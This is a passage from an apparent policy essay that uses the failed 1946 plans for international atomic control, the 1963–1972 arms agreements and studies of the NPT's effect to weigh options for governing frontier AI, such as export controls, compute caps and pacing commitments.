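The controls are strongest against independent rediscovery. Ideas themselves are hard to contain. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, independently of Szilard. Two physicists in Soviet Ukraine worked out a method for making a bomb without knowing of the secret Western work, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) argued, largely from papers published abroad, that a chain reaction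 was feasible. But a rival that rediscovers how to train a frontier model must still pay for the training and get enough chips to do it.

This advantage shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year (an invented rate), a developer with one-eighth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in three years, because three halvings would cut the compute needed to one-eighth. Smuggling shortens the delay further, and AI Frontiers cites reports that large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. It also expects Chinese firms to learn in time to make comparable chips themselves, and concludes that export controls give the country imposing them time but cannot keep the technology from spreading. Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies the governance of new technologies, was similarly sceptical in 2023 of grand hopes for export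 restrictions. China had built atomic and hydrogen bombs despite export controls.

### Secrecy and input control under the transfer test

Secrecy worked best in 1940, when a small community of physicists, persuaded by the war, let one committee screen their work. Leaks mattered less then because a rival still had to build enormous plants. Frontier AI is similar only in that a few companies make the leading models. Those companies compete, no common body screens what they release, and a rival who gets the weights doesn't need to build such plants. Companies can partly make up for this by guarding the weights rather than the ideas, since they can keep a file on a limited number of well-protected machines, but their engineers necessarily know the training methods. Guarding the weights doesn't stop other developers from publishing, and a voluntary pact among developers could fail, as Szilard's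 did, because one party refused.

AI chips are scarce for now, and scarcity made fissile material controllable. Unlike fissile material, which a bomb uses up, chips can be reused to train more models. Export controls can delay a rival that has not yet trained a dangerous model, and scarcity might also make chips worth counting under a treaty. These measures have much less effect on a model that already exists, so they would need to be paired with rules on how developers protect model weights and when they may publish them.

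## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. Secrecy might delay other countries for a few years, but after that only an agreement could prevent an arms race. In December Stalin accepted the creation of a United Nations commission to propose one. The US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to decide what the United States should offer. The committee appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency; Oppenheimer; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They worked almost full-time for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,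 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, presented their plan in March.

### Why inspection alone would not do

The consultants began with the common proposal to outlaw the bomb, let every country develop atomic power, and send inspectors to catch violators. They unanimously rejected it, mainly because producing atomic power and building a bomb involve many of the same steps. If a country may lawfully run reactors that make plutonium, an inspector who finds one has not found a violation and must work out what its owners intend to do with the plutonium.

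Inspection also posed practical difficulties. A single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. Good scientists would not want a job policing and auditing, but without them the inspectorate would fall behind, because inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. National rivalry would make this worse, since a country that suspected others of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

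### An authority that owns the mines

The consultants therefore looked for the activities that nations would have to give up altogether. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material from it, and turning that into a weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on these activities. It would control the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material with the help of uranium), run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives.

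Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and operating power stations on "denatured" fuel. This was fissile material mixed with a substance that made it useless for a bomb until the substance was removed.

This monopoly would make inspection much simpler. Once only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would no longer have to judge its owner's motives. The Authority's engineers would also visit licensed reactors to give technical help, and would notice much of what an inspector needed to see. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority could take its evidence to an international court, which might ask the government to let them in.

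The plan relied on the fact that no chain reaction was possible without uranium, which occurred in rich ores in only a few places and had few other commercial uses. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Bostrom later imagined a similar case involving glass and batteries.

Under the 1946 plan, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others could respond by seizing those on theirs. The Authority was not expected to defend its plants by force.

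The plan had at least one technical flaw. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early attempts to control the bomb, points out that denaturing in the sense the plan required is not technically possible. The consultants had estimated that a country that diverted fuel from a power station would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Without denaturing, other states would have had less warning, and the Authority would probably have had to take over many of the power stations that the plan left in national hands. So even if every state had accepted the plan in 1946, it would have needed major changes.

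### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American offer. Baruch kept the Authority and the line between safe and dangerous work, but in his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he made punishment central. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers on the Security Council could veto such penalties, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. He argued that once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

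Acheson and Lilienthal did not accept Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their report had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that UN delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been a threat of war, which required no vote. Baruch's demand therefore gained the United States very little and gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse.

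Baruch was only partly responsible for the order of steps. The consultants had left most of the order to negotiation, but they too put control of raw materials first. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons. Acheson's covering letter added that the country need not stop making bombs when the Authority began work. Baruch went further, making it a condition that the system of control and punishment be working before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock. Zaidi and Dafoe also say that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, but his speech is less definite. It still calls for the Authority to bring uranium under its "dominion" and lets the form of control depend on the deposit.

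### The Soviet answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It reversed the order by having states first ban the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. (A cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations says three months from signature.) Each state would pass laws against violations within six months, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

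American critics complained that this left each government to punish itself. In July Gromyko answered that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. Soviet diplomats also objected that the Authority would amount to a trust that the United States dominated through its reliable voting majority, according to a 1949 account held by the National Library of New Zealand.

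The commission voted twice in December. On the 20th it approved the American plan in principle by 10 votes to 0, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko refusing to take part in the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved* (1946). On the 30th it approved its full report, again by 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home on the 30th and the New York Herald Tribune dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* both record a vote in the commission that day. Later accounts misreport this second vote. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates it to the 31st.

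The plan got through the commission despite the abstentions, but the report then went to the Security Council. Time noted that the next two stages would require unanimity. The Soviet Union could block the plan there with the same veto that Baruch wanted to restrict. The plan had failed by early 1947, and the much weaker IAEA was not created until 1957.

### The sequencing problem

Each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk. That can prevent an agreement even when both sides would gain from it.

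Suppose state A has atomic bombs and state B does not. They agree on five steps, in roughly the order the Americans had in mind. The invented scores below show how each state would fare if the process stopped for good after a given step, with 0 meaning that it never started.

| Last step completed | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Authority surveys uranium in both states | +1 | −2 |
| 2. The Authority takes over the mines in both states | +3 | −4 |
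| 3. A shares its know-how, and the Authority builds plants in B | +1 | −1 |
| 4. A stops making bombs and hands over its plants | −1 | +1 |
| 5. A gives up its bombs | +2 | +2 |

B is exposed first. The survey shows A where B's mines are, and step 2 takes away the uranium B would need for a bomb, while A still has its stockpile. A is exposed only at step 4, when B has the know-how and could seize the plants on its soil. Both states would rather finish than never start, but A would do best by stopping after step 2. B can see this, expects to end up at −4, and refuses to begin. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the same feature of Baruch's plan as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have given up so little in the early stages that it could have abandoned the process, losing almost nothing.

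B might still join if it trusted A enough. If p is the chance that A carries on to the end rather than stopping after step 2, B gains on average only if

2p − 4(1 − p) > 0,

so p must be more than two-thirds. By the time Baruch spoke, few people in Moscow can have put it that high.

The Soviet proposal swapped the roles, with A destroying its bombs while B's mines and laboratories stayed hidden. B would then do best by keeping them hidden, so A would refuse the proposal.

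Smaller steps reduce the trust needed. If A gave up some bombs for each region that the Authority surveyed, and this cut B's worst loss from 4 to 1, B would only need p to be above one-third. The plan that the State Department prepared for Byrnes to take to Moscow in December 1945 had a looser sequence, which allowed work on a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. But some concessions are hard to divide. A would still know where B's mines were if the deal collapsed, and A's last ten bombs may frighten B almost as much as the first hundred.

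The answer also depends on how much A gains by stopping early. A's advantage might last only a few years, because B could expel the Authority and start mining again. The consultants expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years anyway. If A therefore valued stopping at less than +2, it would prefer to finish, and the remaining obstacle would be B's doubt about A's intentions.

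### Could a better plan have succeeded?

The sequencing explanation is the most hopeful because it implies that smaller steps, or the same steps in a different order, might have produced a treaty.

One explanation is that Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans offered, in which case no plan could have worked. The Soviet programme sped up after Hiroshima and continued throughout the talks. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, following the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. But Stalin would also have kept building in 1946 if he had only distrusted this particular offer, and the United States kept building too. Soviet conduct during the talks is therefore weak evidence about how he would have answered a better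 offer. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American one.

Another explanation is that Soviet society was closed to outsiders. The plan needed geologists who could return to any region as geological knowledge improved, and a government that kept foreigners away from most of its territory was unlikely to admit them. Negotiators could have asked for less access, but then the Authority might have missed a hidden mine. On this view, negotiators could hardly have found a better plan, because anything Stalin would sign would have been too weak to reassure Washington.

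American politics also made the offer tougher. Relations with the Soviet Union had soured before the consultants finished. In February and March 1946, the discovery of a Soviet spy ring became public, Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have changed the plan because he wanted to be more than a messenger for other people's ideas, to protect private business, or to limit the American loss if the plan failed. By the middle of the year, they say, the administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. Different people in Washington might have made a more generous offer, but any treaty would still have needed the Senate's consent, and a more generous one would have been harder for senators to accept.

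Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They cite mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, conflicting interests around the world, and very different expectations of the talks. This seems right. A fairer order of steps was probably necessary for agreement, but it would not have opened Soviet territory or made Stalin want a deal. The episode is better evidence that a treaty of this kind fails when the stronger side keeps its advantage until last than that a fairer treaty would have succeeded.

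### Who would go first on AI?

People who apply the episode to AI draw different lessons from it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. It describes the surrender of power in arms control as largely symbolic and calls for agreements designed to make it easier. But in 1946 the surrender would have been much more than symbolic, because states would have handed over mines, plants, maps and eventually bombs, and each feared being left defenceless halfway through.

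An international monopoly on the most dangerous AI work would follow the Acheson–Lilienthal plan most closely. A joint laboratory might do all training above a certain level of compute. This would keep the best feature of the 1946 plan, because any other run of that size would be a violation whatever the developer intended. But the laboratory would be of little use without the leading developers' methods, so they would have to share them early, whereas the Americans could have kept the bomb's design to themselves until a late stage. Countries that were behind would have to declare their data centres and stop trying to catch up on their own. Nobody could be sure that a company had not kept a copy of the model weights it handed over. And advanced chips, unlike uranium in 1946, are already widely used for ordinary commercial work.

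Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state is certain that it can retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. In the example, the leader's reward for stopping early could therefore keep growing. The consultants wanted the Authority to do its own research on explosives so that it would stay ahead of anyone who cheated. An AI authority that did the same would be building the systems that people feared, and even with a monopoly it could have an accident, because a laboratory can have one without a rival to hurry it.

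Defenders of a monopoly can answer sceptics as the consultants did in 1946, by asking them to name a tolerable alternative. They can also argue that the politics may be easier now. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that today's great powers know more about one another than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests conflict less completely. But they also point out that radical plans got a hearing in 1946 partly because a terrible war had just ended. AI has not emerged from such a war, and it has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

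A treaty to prohibit superintelligence would begin with a ban, as Gromyko's proposal did, but its defenders have a good answer to the sequencing problem. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no state would have to destroy one while its rival watched. All states would give up the same future option on the same day. This is an advantage over 1946, though the sacrifice would still be unequal, because the country that expected to build one first would lose the most.

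The consultants' objection to outlawing the bomb is harder to answer. Much of the work that leads to a forbidden AI system also leads to a useful one, so a bare promise would leave each side guessing at the other's intentions. If the treaty instead capped the compute that anyone could use for training, inspectors could look for a forbidden activity without having to judge its purpose. But one side would have to reveal the location and use of its data centres first, which is the same problem that the uranium survey raised. Rivals could reduce this problem by opening similar facilities to inspection simultaneously, a few at a time, before either accepted a strict cap.

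Proposals to pace AI development require less at the start than the 1946 plan did. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and accepts some delay, but it keeps its models, chips and staff, and it can withdraw if others do nothing. Because even its worst loss is small, it needs little trust to begin.

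The first step is easy because it leaves each company's position largely intact, which is also the weakness of starting there. The second step is where a leader might lose its lead. A company could stop after the first with a better reputation and no slower progress, much as state A would like to stop once the Authority has taken over the mines. Defenders of pacing can reply that evaluators would give each company evidence about the others that nobody has today, making the second step less risky. That depends on what the evaluators may see and whom they may tell. If they can share their findings only with the company they evaluate, its rivals will have no more reason to slow down than before.

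## When did nuclear rivals accept limits, and did the limits work?

For seventeen years after Baruch and Gromyko presented their plans, the United States and the Soviet Union built bombs with almost no agreed limits. Then, between 1963 and 1972, they agreed to stop testing above ground, to discourage other countries from getting the bomb, and to cap their missiles and missile defences. These agreements required much less than Baruch's 1946 plan. Neither country had to give up control of its mines or laboratories, and each kept enough weapons to destroy the other.

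*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. A government finds a limit desirable when a weapon's horrors, or its power to upset the political order, outweigh its military value. Feasibility depends partly on how clearly the parties can define the limit. By the 1960s the horrors of nuclear weapons were well known, but the American and Soviet governments still needed specific reasons to agree to each limit.

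### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island while his commanders prepared to invade. After nearly two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

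Both leaders had made their decisions with poor information. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Letters between the two leaders took hours to arrive.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It limited no weapons and required no concessions from either side, which helps explain why it came first. In August they joined Britain in signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

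The Cuban missile crisis probably made the leaders readier to settle for a partial ban, but the three governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958, partly because fallout from explosions such as Castle Bravo had alarmed the public. The talks stalled over how many inspections it would take to tell an underground test from an earthquake, and in 1963 the governments resolved this by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

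Kennedy also moved first, announcing in June that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. In this approach, which strategists call graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, one side makes a small, visible concession and waits to see whether the other responds. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the great powers could use it for AI. Among companies, Anthropic made this kind of move when it admitted outside evaluators before its rivals did.

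### Why parity came before the missile treaties

In the 1940s and 1950s the United States enlarged its stockpile to keep its lead over the Soviet Union. As that lead shrank, both countries came to rely on being able to retaliate after any attack, but each still sought an advantage through larger weapons, more warheads per missile and better defences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the resulting instability led to the era of arms control. They date the loss of most of the American advantage to the early 1960s, which seems early because the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles only towards the end of the decade, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969.

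Parity mattered because a freeze preserves whatever ranking exists when it begins. In 1946 a freeze would have left the Soviet Union with no bomb. By 1969 the Soviet Union could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority, and American leaders could see that any new lead would be expensive and brief. Parity was only approximate. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, while the United States had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, so each government could tell its critics at home that it had not accepted second place.

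The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, restricted defences against missiles. Suppose a country expects 200 of its missiles to survive a surprise attack and thinks 100 must get through to deter its rival. If the rival builds defences that can stop 150, only 50 will get through, so the country builds more missiles, and the rival then wants more interceptors. The treaty at first allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and later only one site. Both governments left most of their people exposed to retaliation because that exposure gave each side a reason not to strike first.

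The agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted more warheads to the missiles they had. Developers would probably respond to a limit on AI in a similar way, by putting their effort into whatever it left out. A cap on training compute, for instance, would encourage them to find methods that need less of it.

### The bargain in the NPT

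The two rivals already shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. China's first test, in 1964, surprised them both. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes their cooperation on the NPT to that surprise. Moscow also feared a West German bomb, and Washington feared that each new nuclear state would tempt its neighbours to follow.

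The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on their civilian nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

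*Is the NPT unraveling?* explains that the treaty promised disarmament because few people expected other countries to forgo the bomb forever while five states kept it. But the obligations on the two sides are very unequal. Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted uranium, whereas the duty to negotiate disarmament sets no deadline or number of warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina dismissed the result as "the disarmament of the disarmed". More than 190 states nevertheless joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

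### Experts who could say what a good limit was

Somebody also had to persuade governments that an agreement with an enemy could make them safer. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) gives a key role to an American epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should do about it. No two nuclear-armed sides had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one came from these experts' theories and models. Adler describes several factions among the experts that disagreed on some things but had enough in common to stand together against their opponents. Governments took up the experts' ideas, which then spread abroad.

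The ABM Treaty shows how rivals could come to accept limits. In June 1967 the American defence secretary told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only speed up the arms race. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending one's own country could be the problem. Five years later his government signed the treaty, which was based on that argument. The argument may have persuaded Soviet leaders, but they also had reason to fear that American defences would turn out better than their own, and the treaty protected them from that.

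Maas (2019) draws three lessons from the nuclear record in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions. Organised communities of experts can initiate arms control. Many military uses of AI will remain susceptible to "normal accidents", failures that occur in complex, tightly linked systems even when people run them competently, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

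The lesson about norms depends on whether the NPT changed what states did, and scholars disagree about that. The lesson about experts is easier to support, though their influence varies widely. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, points out that whether such a community of experts exists is not a yes-or-no question. The lesson about accidents is that an agreement might not be enough to prevent them. A treaty that kept a person in charge of every weapon could still fail if that person had only seconds to decide and nothing but a machine's summary to rely on.

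### Does AI have a shock, parity or a consensus?

AI has been involved in alarming incidents, but none has frightened rival leaders as the Cuban missile crisis did. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) opens with an American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Citing an investigation by Military Times, Wan and colleagues attribute the strike to the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting platform that had used outdated data marking the school as a military site. People had also failed to check the data, so observers can disagree about how far this was an AI disaster. The strike also did not frighten the governments whose agreement a treaty would need. In 1962 the leaders of both superpowers feared for their own countries during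 the same two weeks, but the United States and China have had no such experience with AI.

Parity in AI is harder to recognise than parity in missiles. Nuclear rivals could count each other's launchers by satellite, and a lead in launchers took years to build. Researchers can compare AI models on tests, but the ranking may change within months, and each side can hope that its next model will put it well ahead. The United States is trying to preserve a lead through chip controls, so it has evidently not accepted parity as the basis for a deal. Parity also might not calm the competition, since in the race model that Stafford and colleagues built, the danger arises when competitors are closely matched.

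Experts on AI agree on less than the arms controllers did, and many work for the firms that a limit would restrict. McNamara notes that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes were, and that large sums of money may distort what some of them say. He also thinks experts had real influence in 2023, when their doubts about voluntary guidelines contributed to the first binding American safety rules for AI. President Trump revoked the order containing those rules in January 2025, which suggests that expert consensus achieves little if a change of government can undo the resulting rules.

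Agreement is wider on one narrow point, that machines should not replace human judgement in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. But Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that governments have no agreed definitions of human control, no rules and no means of holding one another to account. An officer might formally approve each launch but choose from options that an algorithm had ranked, under time pressure that AI had increased. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to commit formally to human control and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from escalating towards nuclear use.

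By these comparisons, AI is closer to the stage of the 1963 hotline than to that of the 1972 missile limits. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone builds. They also want AI researchers to lead the work on how to verify compliance with a future agreement, because there is no accepted way yet to detect what a model might do wrong.

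For states tired of waiting for the great powers, Wan and colleagues recommend the method behind the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. The ban's supporters agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no state had a veto, and included campaign groups. The treaty gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. Wan and colleagues think the ban has still damaged the reputation of those who use them. A similar ban on some autonomous weapons might do the same. But a treaty made this way would not be a limit between rivals, and it would do little about frontier AI if the two countries with the strongest developers refused to join.

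### What happened to states and warheads

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, up from four in March 1963, when Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25. CSIS notes that dozens now have the money and skill to build them. People usually judge nonproliferation by comparing Kennedy's figure with today's nine, but the gap does not measure what the nonproliferation treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing a danger without estimating how likely it was, and he wanted support for a test ban.

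The number of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent, from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, including retired ones that await dismantling. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, with about 1,700 deployed on each side.

SALT deserves little direct credit for this fall, since the world total kept rising for fourteen years after 1972. The large cuts came as the Cold War ended. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START, signed in 1991, cut long-range weapons. But in the autumn of 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Better relations probably explain both the cuts and the treaties. The treaties added fixed numbers and a way to check them, which helped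 preserve the cuts after relations worsened again.

Defenders of SALT can fairly argue that it was meant to make the competition more predictable and a first strike less tempting, not to shrink the arsenals. A rising number of warheads therefore does not prove that SALT failed, but success at these aims is hard to measure.

After the test ban, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. France, which had not signed, stopped in 1974, and China stopped in 1980. Testing moved underground, where the United States exploded far more devices than it had in the open air. The treaty therefore protected people from fallout almost completely but did much less to slow weapons development.

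### Measuring the effect of the NPT

It is harder to tell whether the NPT itself stopped countries from building bombs, because governments chose whether to join. States may have joined because they already did not want the bomb, in which case membership reflected their restraint rather than caused it.

Comparing how often members and non-members pursue the bomb can make the treaty look very effective even when it has had no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb and that the treaty changes nobody's mind. Of the 80 states that do not want it, 76 join, and so do 4 of the 20 that do. Four of the 80 members then pursue a bomb (5 per cent), compared with 16 of the 20 non-members (80 per cent).

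CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how researchers have tried to address this problem. Of thirteen statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu then tried a better comparison. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated, from what they knew about it, how likely it was to have ratified the NPT. They matched cases inside the treaty with very similar cases outside it, and ran a regression on the matched sample.

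They estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member. They also found that the treaty made countries significantly less likely to get the bomb.

Matching answers the objection only if the data capture what governments wanted. Two countries may look alike on paper while one has a leader who wants the bomb and has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this and calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but such differences could still exist. The data are also thin. Few countries have tried to build a bomb, most of those that did kept it secret, and a different judgement about when a handful of programmes began or ended can change a result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics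 can ever settle the question. The direction of the estimated effect seems more believable than its size.

A treaty could be useful even if it only showed which states were willing to accept limits. Kaplow (2015) argues that when states choose among several such agreements, their choices together reveal what they want, and other governments can act on this. An AI treaty that attracted only cautious states would suggest which others to watch. But membership could also create false confidence, since Iraq and Libya belonged to the NPT while secretly trying to build nuclear weapons.

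Leaders also inherit treaties that they might never have signed. A new government that wants a bomb may find that its predecessor has let in inspectors, and expelling them would alert other countries. North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. CSIS takes the scarcity of such cases as a sign that detection deters, but concedes that deterrence is nearly impossible to prove, because when it works, nothing happens.

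### Alliances and coercion

New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* argues that other factors may have slowed the spread of the bomb more than the treaty did. Alliances are the most obvious factor. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons, but they also had American protection, which would have been harder to keep if they had gone against Washington's wishes. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the treaty's Cold War success to a kind of collusion, in which each superpower held back its allies on the understanding that the other would do the same.

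This explanation fits the 1960s well, when the treaty took shape in a world with two dominant powers (European Leadership Network, 2024). It fits the later history less well, since China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, when nobody needed to keep a Soviet–American bargain. CSIS concludes that the treaty must have some further logic, which researchers have yet to identify.

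The NPT has no means of enforcement, so states that wanted to stop a bomb programme had to use sanctions, threats or force, as Israel did with its air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The treaty still helped governments see where pressure might be needed, as when IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described Iran's secret nuclear work. But inspections largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed.

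The treaty probably needed alliances or force to succeed, and they probably needed the treaty, so it may be a mistake to try to divide credit for the result between them. For a nonproliferation treaty on AI to work, the United States and China would probably have to restrain their own partners as well as sign it.

### The argument from luck

Luck may also be a large part of why there has been no nuclear war since 1945. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that officials and scholars are overconfident about how well people can manage nuclear crises, because they tend to credit good outcomes to good management. By luck he means that disaster was avoided for reasons outside anyone's control, or even though control had failed. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports his argument. One reason Kennedy was right to avoid an invasion was the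 presence of short-range warheads in Cuba, which nobody had told him about.

The length of the peace is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, since even a yearly risk of 1 per cent would have left a 44 per cent chance of 81 quiet years. To find out which risks the record does exclude, take the yearly risk p at which 81 quiet years would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036.

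The years without nuclear war, by themselves, rule out only a yearly risk above about 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A risk just below that would produce a nuclear war about every 28 years on average. Ruling out a 1 per cent yearly risk in this way would take almost 300 years without nuclear war.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The danger was much greater in October 1962 than in most months since, and the scare made both leaders more careful. If the risk varied, 3.6 per cent is roughly an upper limit on its average, and some years could still have been very dangerous.

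It also assumes that someone would be alive to record whatever happened. Imagine 1,000 worlds, each with a 5 per cent yearly risk of a nuclear war that leaves no survivors. After 81 years, about 16 would still have historians, all of whom would look back on 81 years without such a war. Historians in a much safer world would see the same record. The quiet years may therefore be even weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests. Philosophers disagree about how much weaker, because some think the fact that anyone has survived is evidence that the risk was low. This problem matters only for wars that would leave no survivors. Most plausible nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them, so the fact that none has been recorded is some evidence that they were not very likely.

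The arithmetic is as consistent with a risk of one in a thousand as with one in fifty, so it doesn't show that the real risk was high. Analysts need other evidence to choose between these estimates, such as archival records of particular crises. But the arithmetic does undercut a common argument for copying nuclear arms control, that the treaties must have worked because the world is still here. The treaties' effects on testing, missile numbers and the spread of weapons are better evidence of whether they worked.

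### Arms control in 2026

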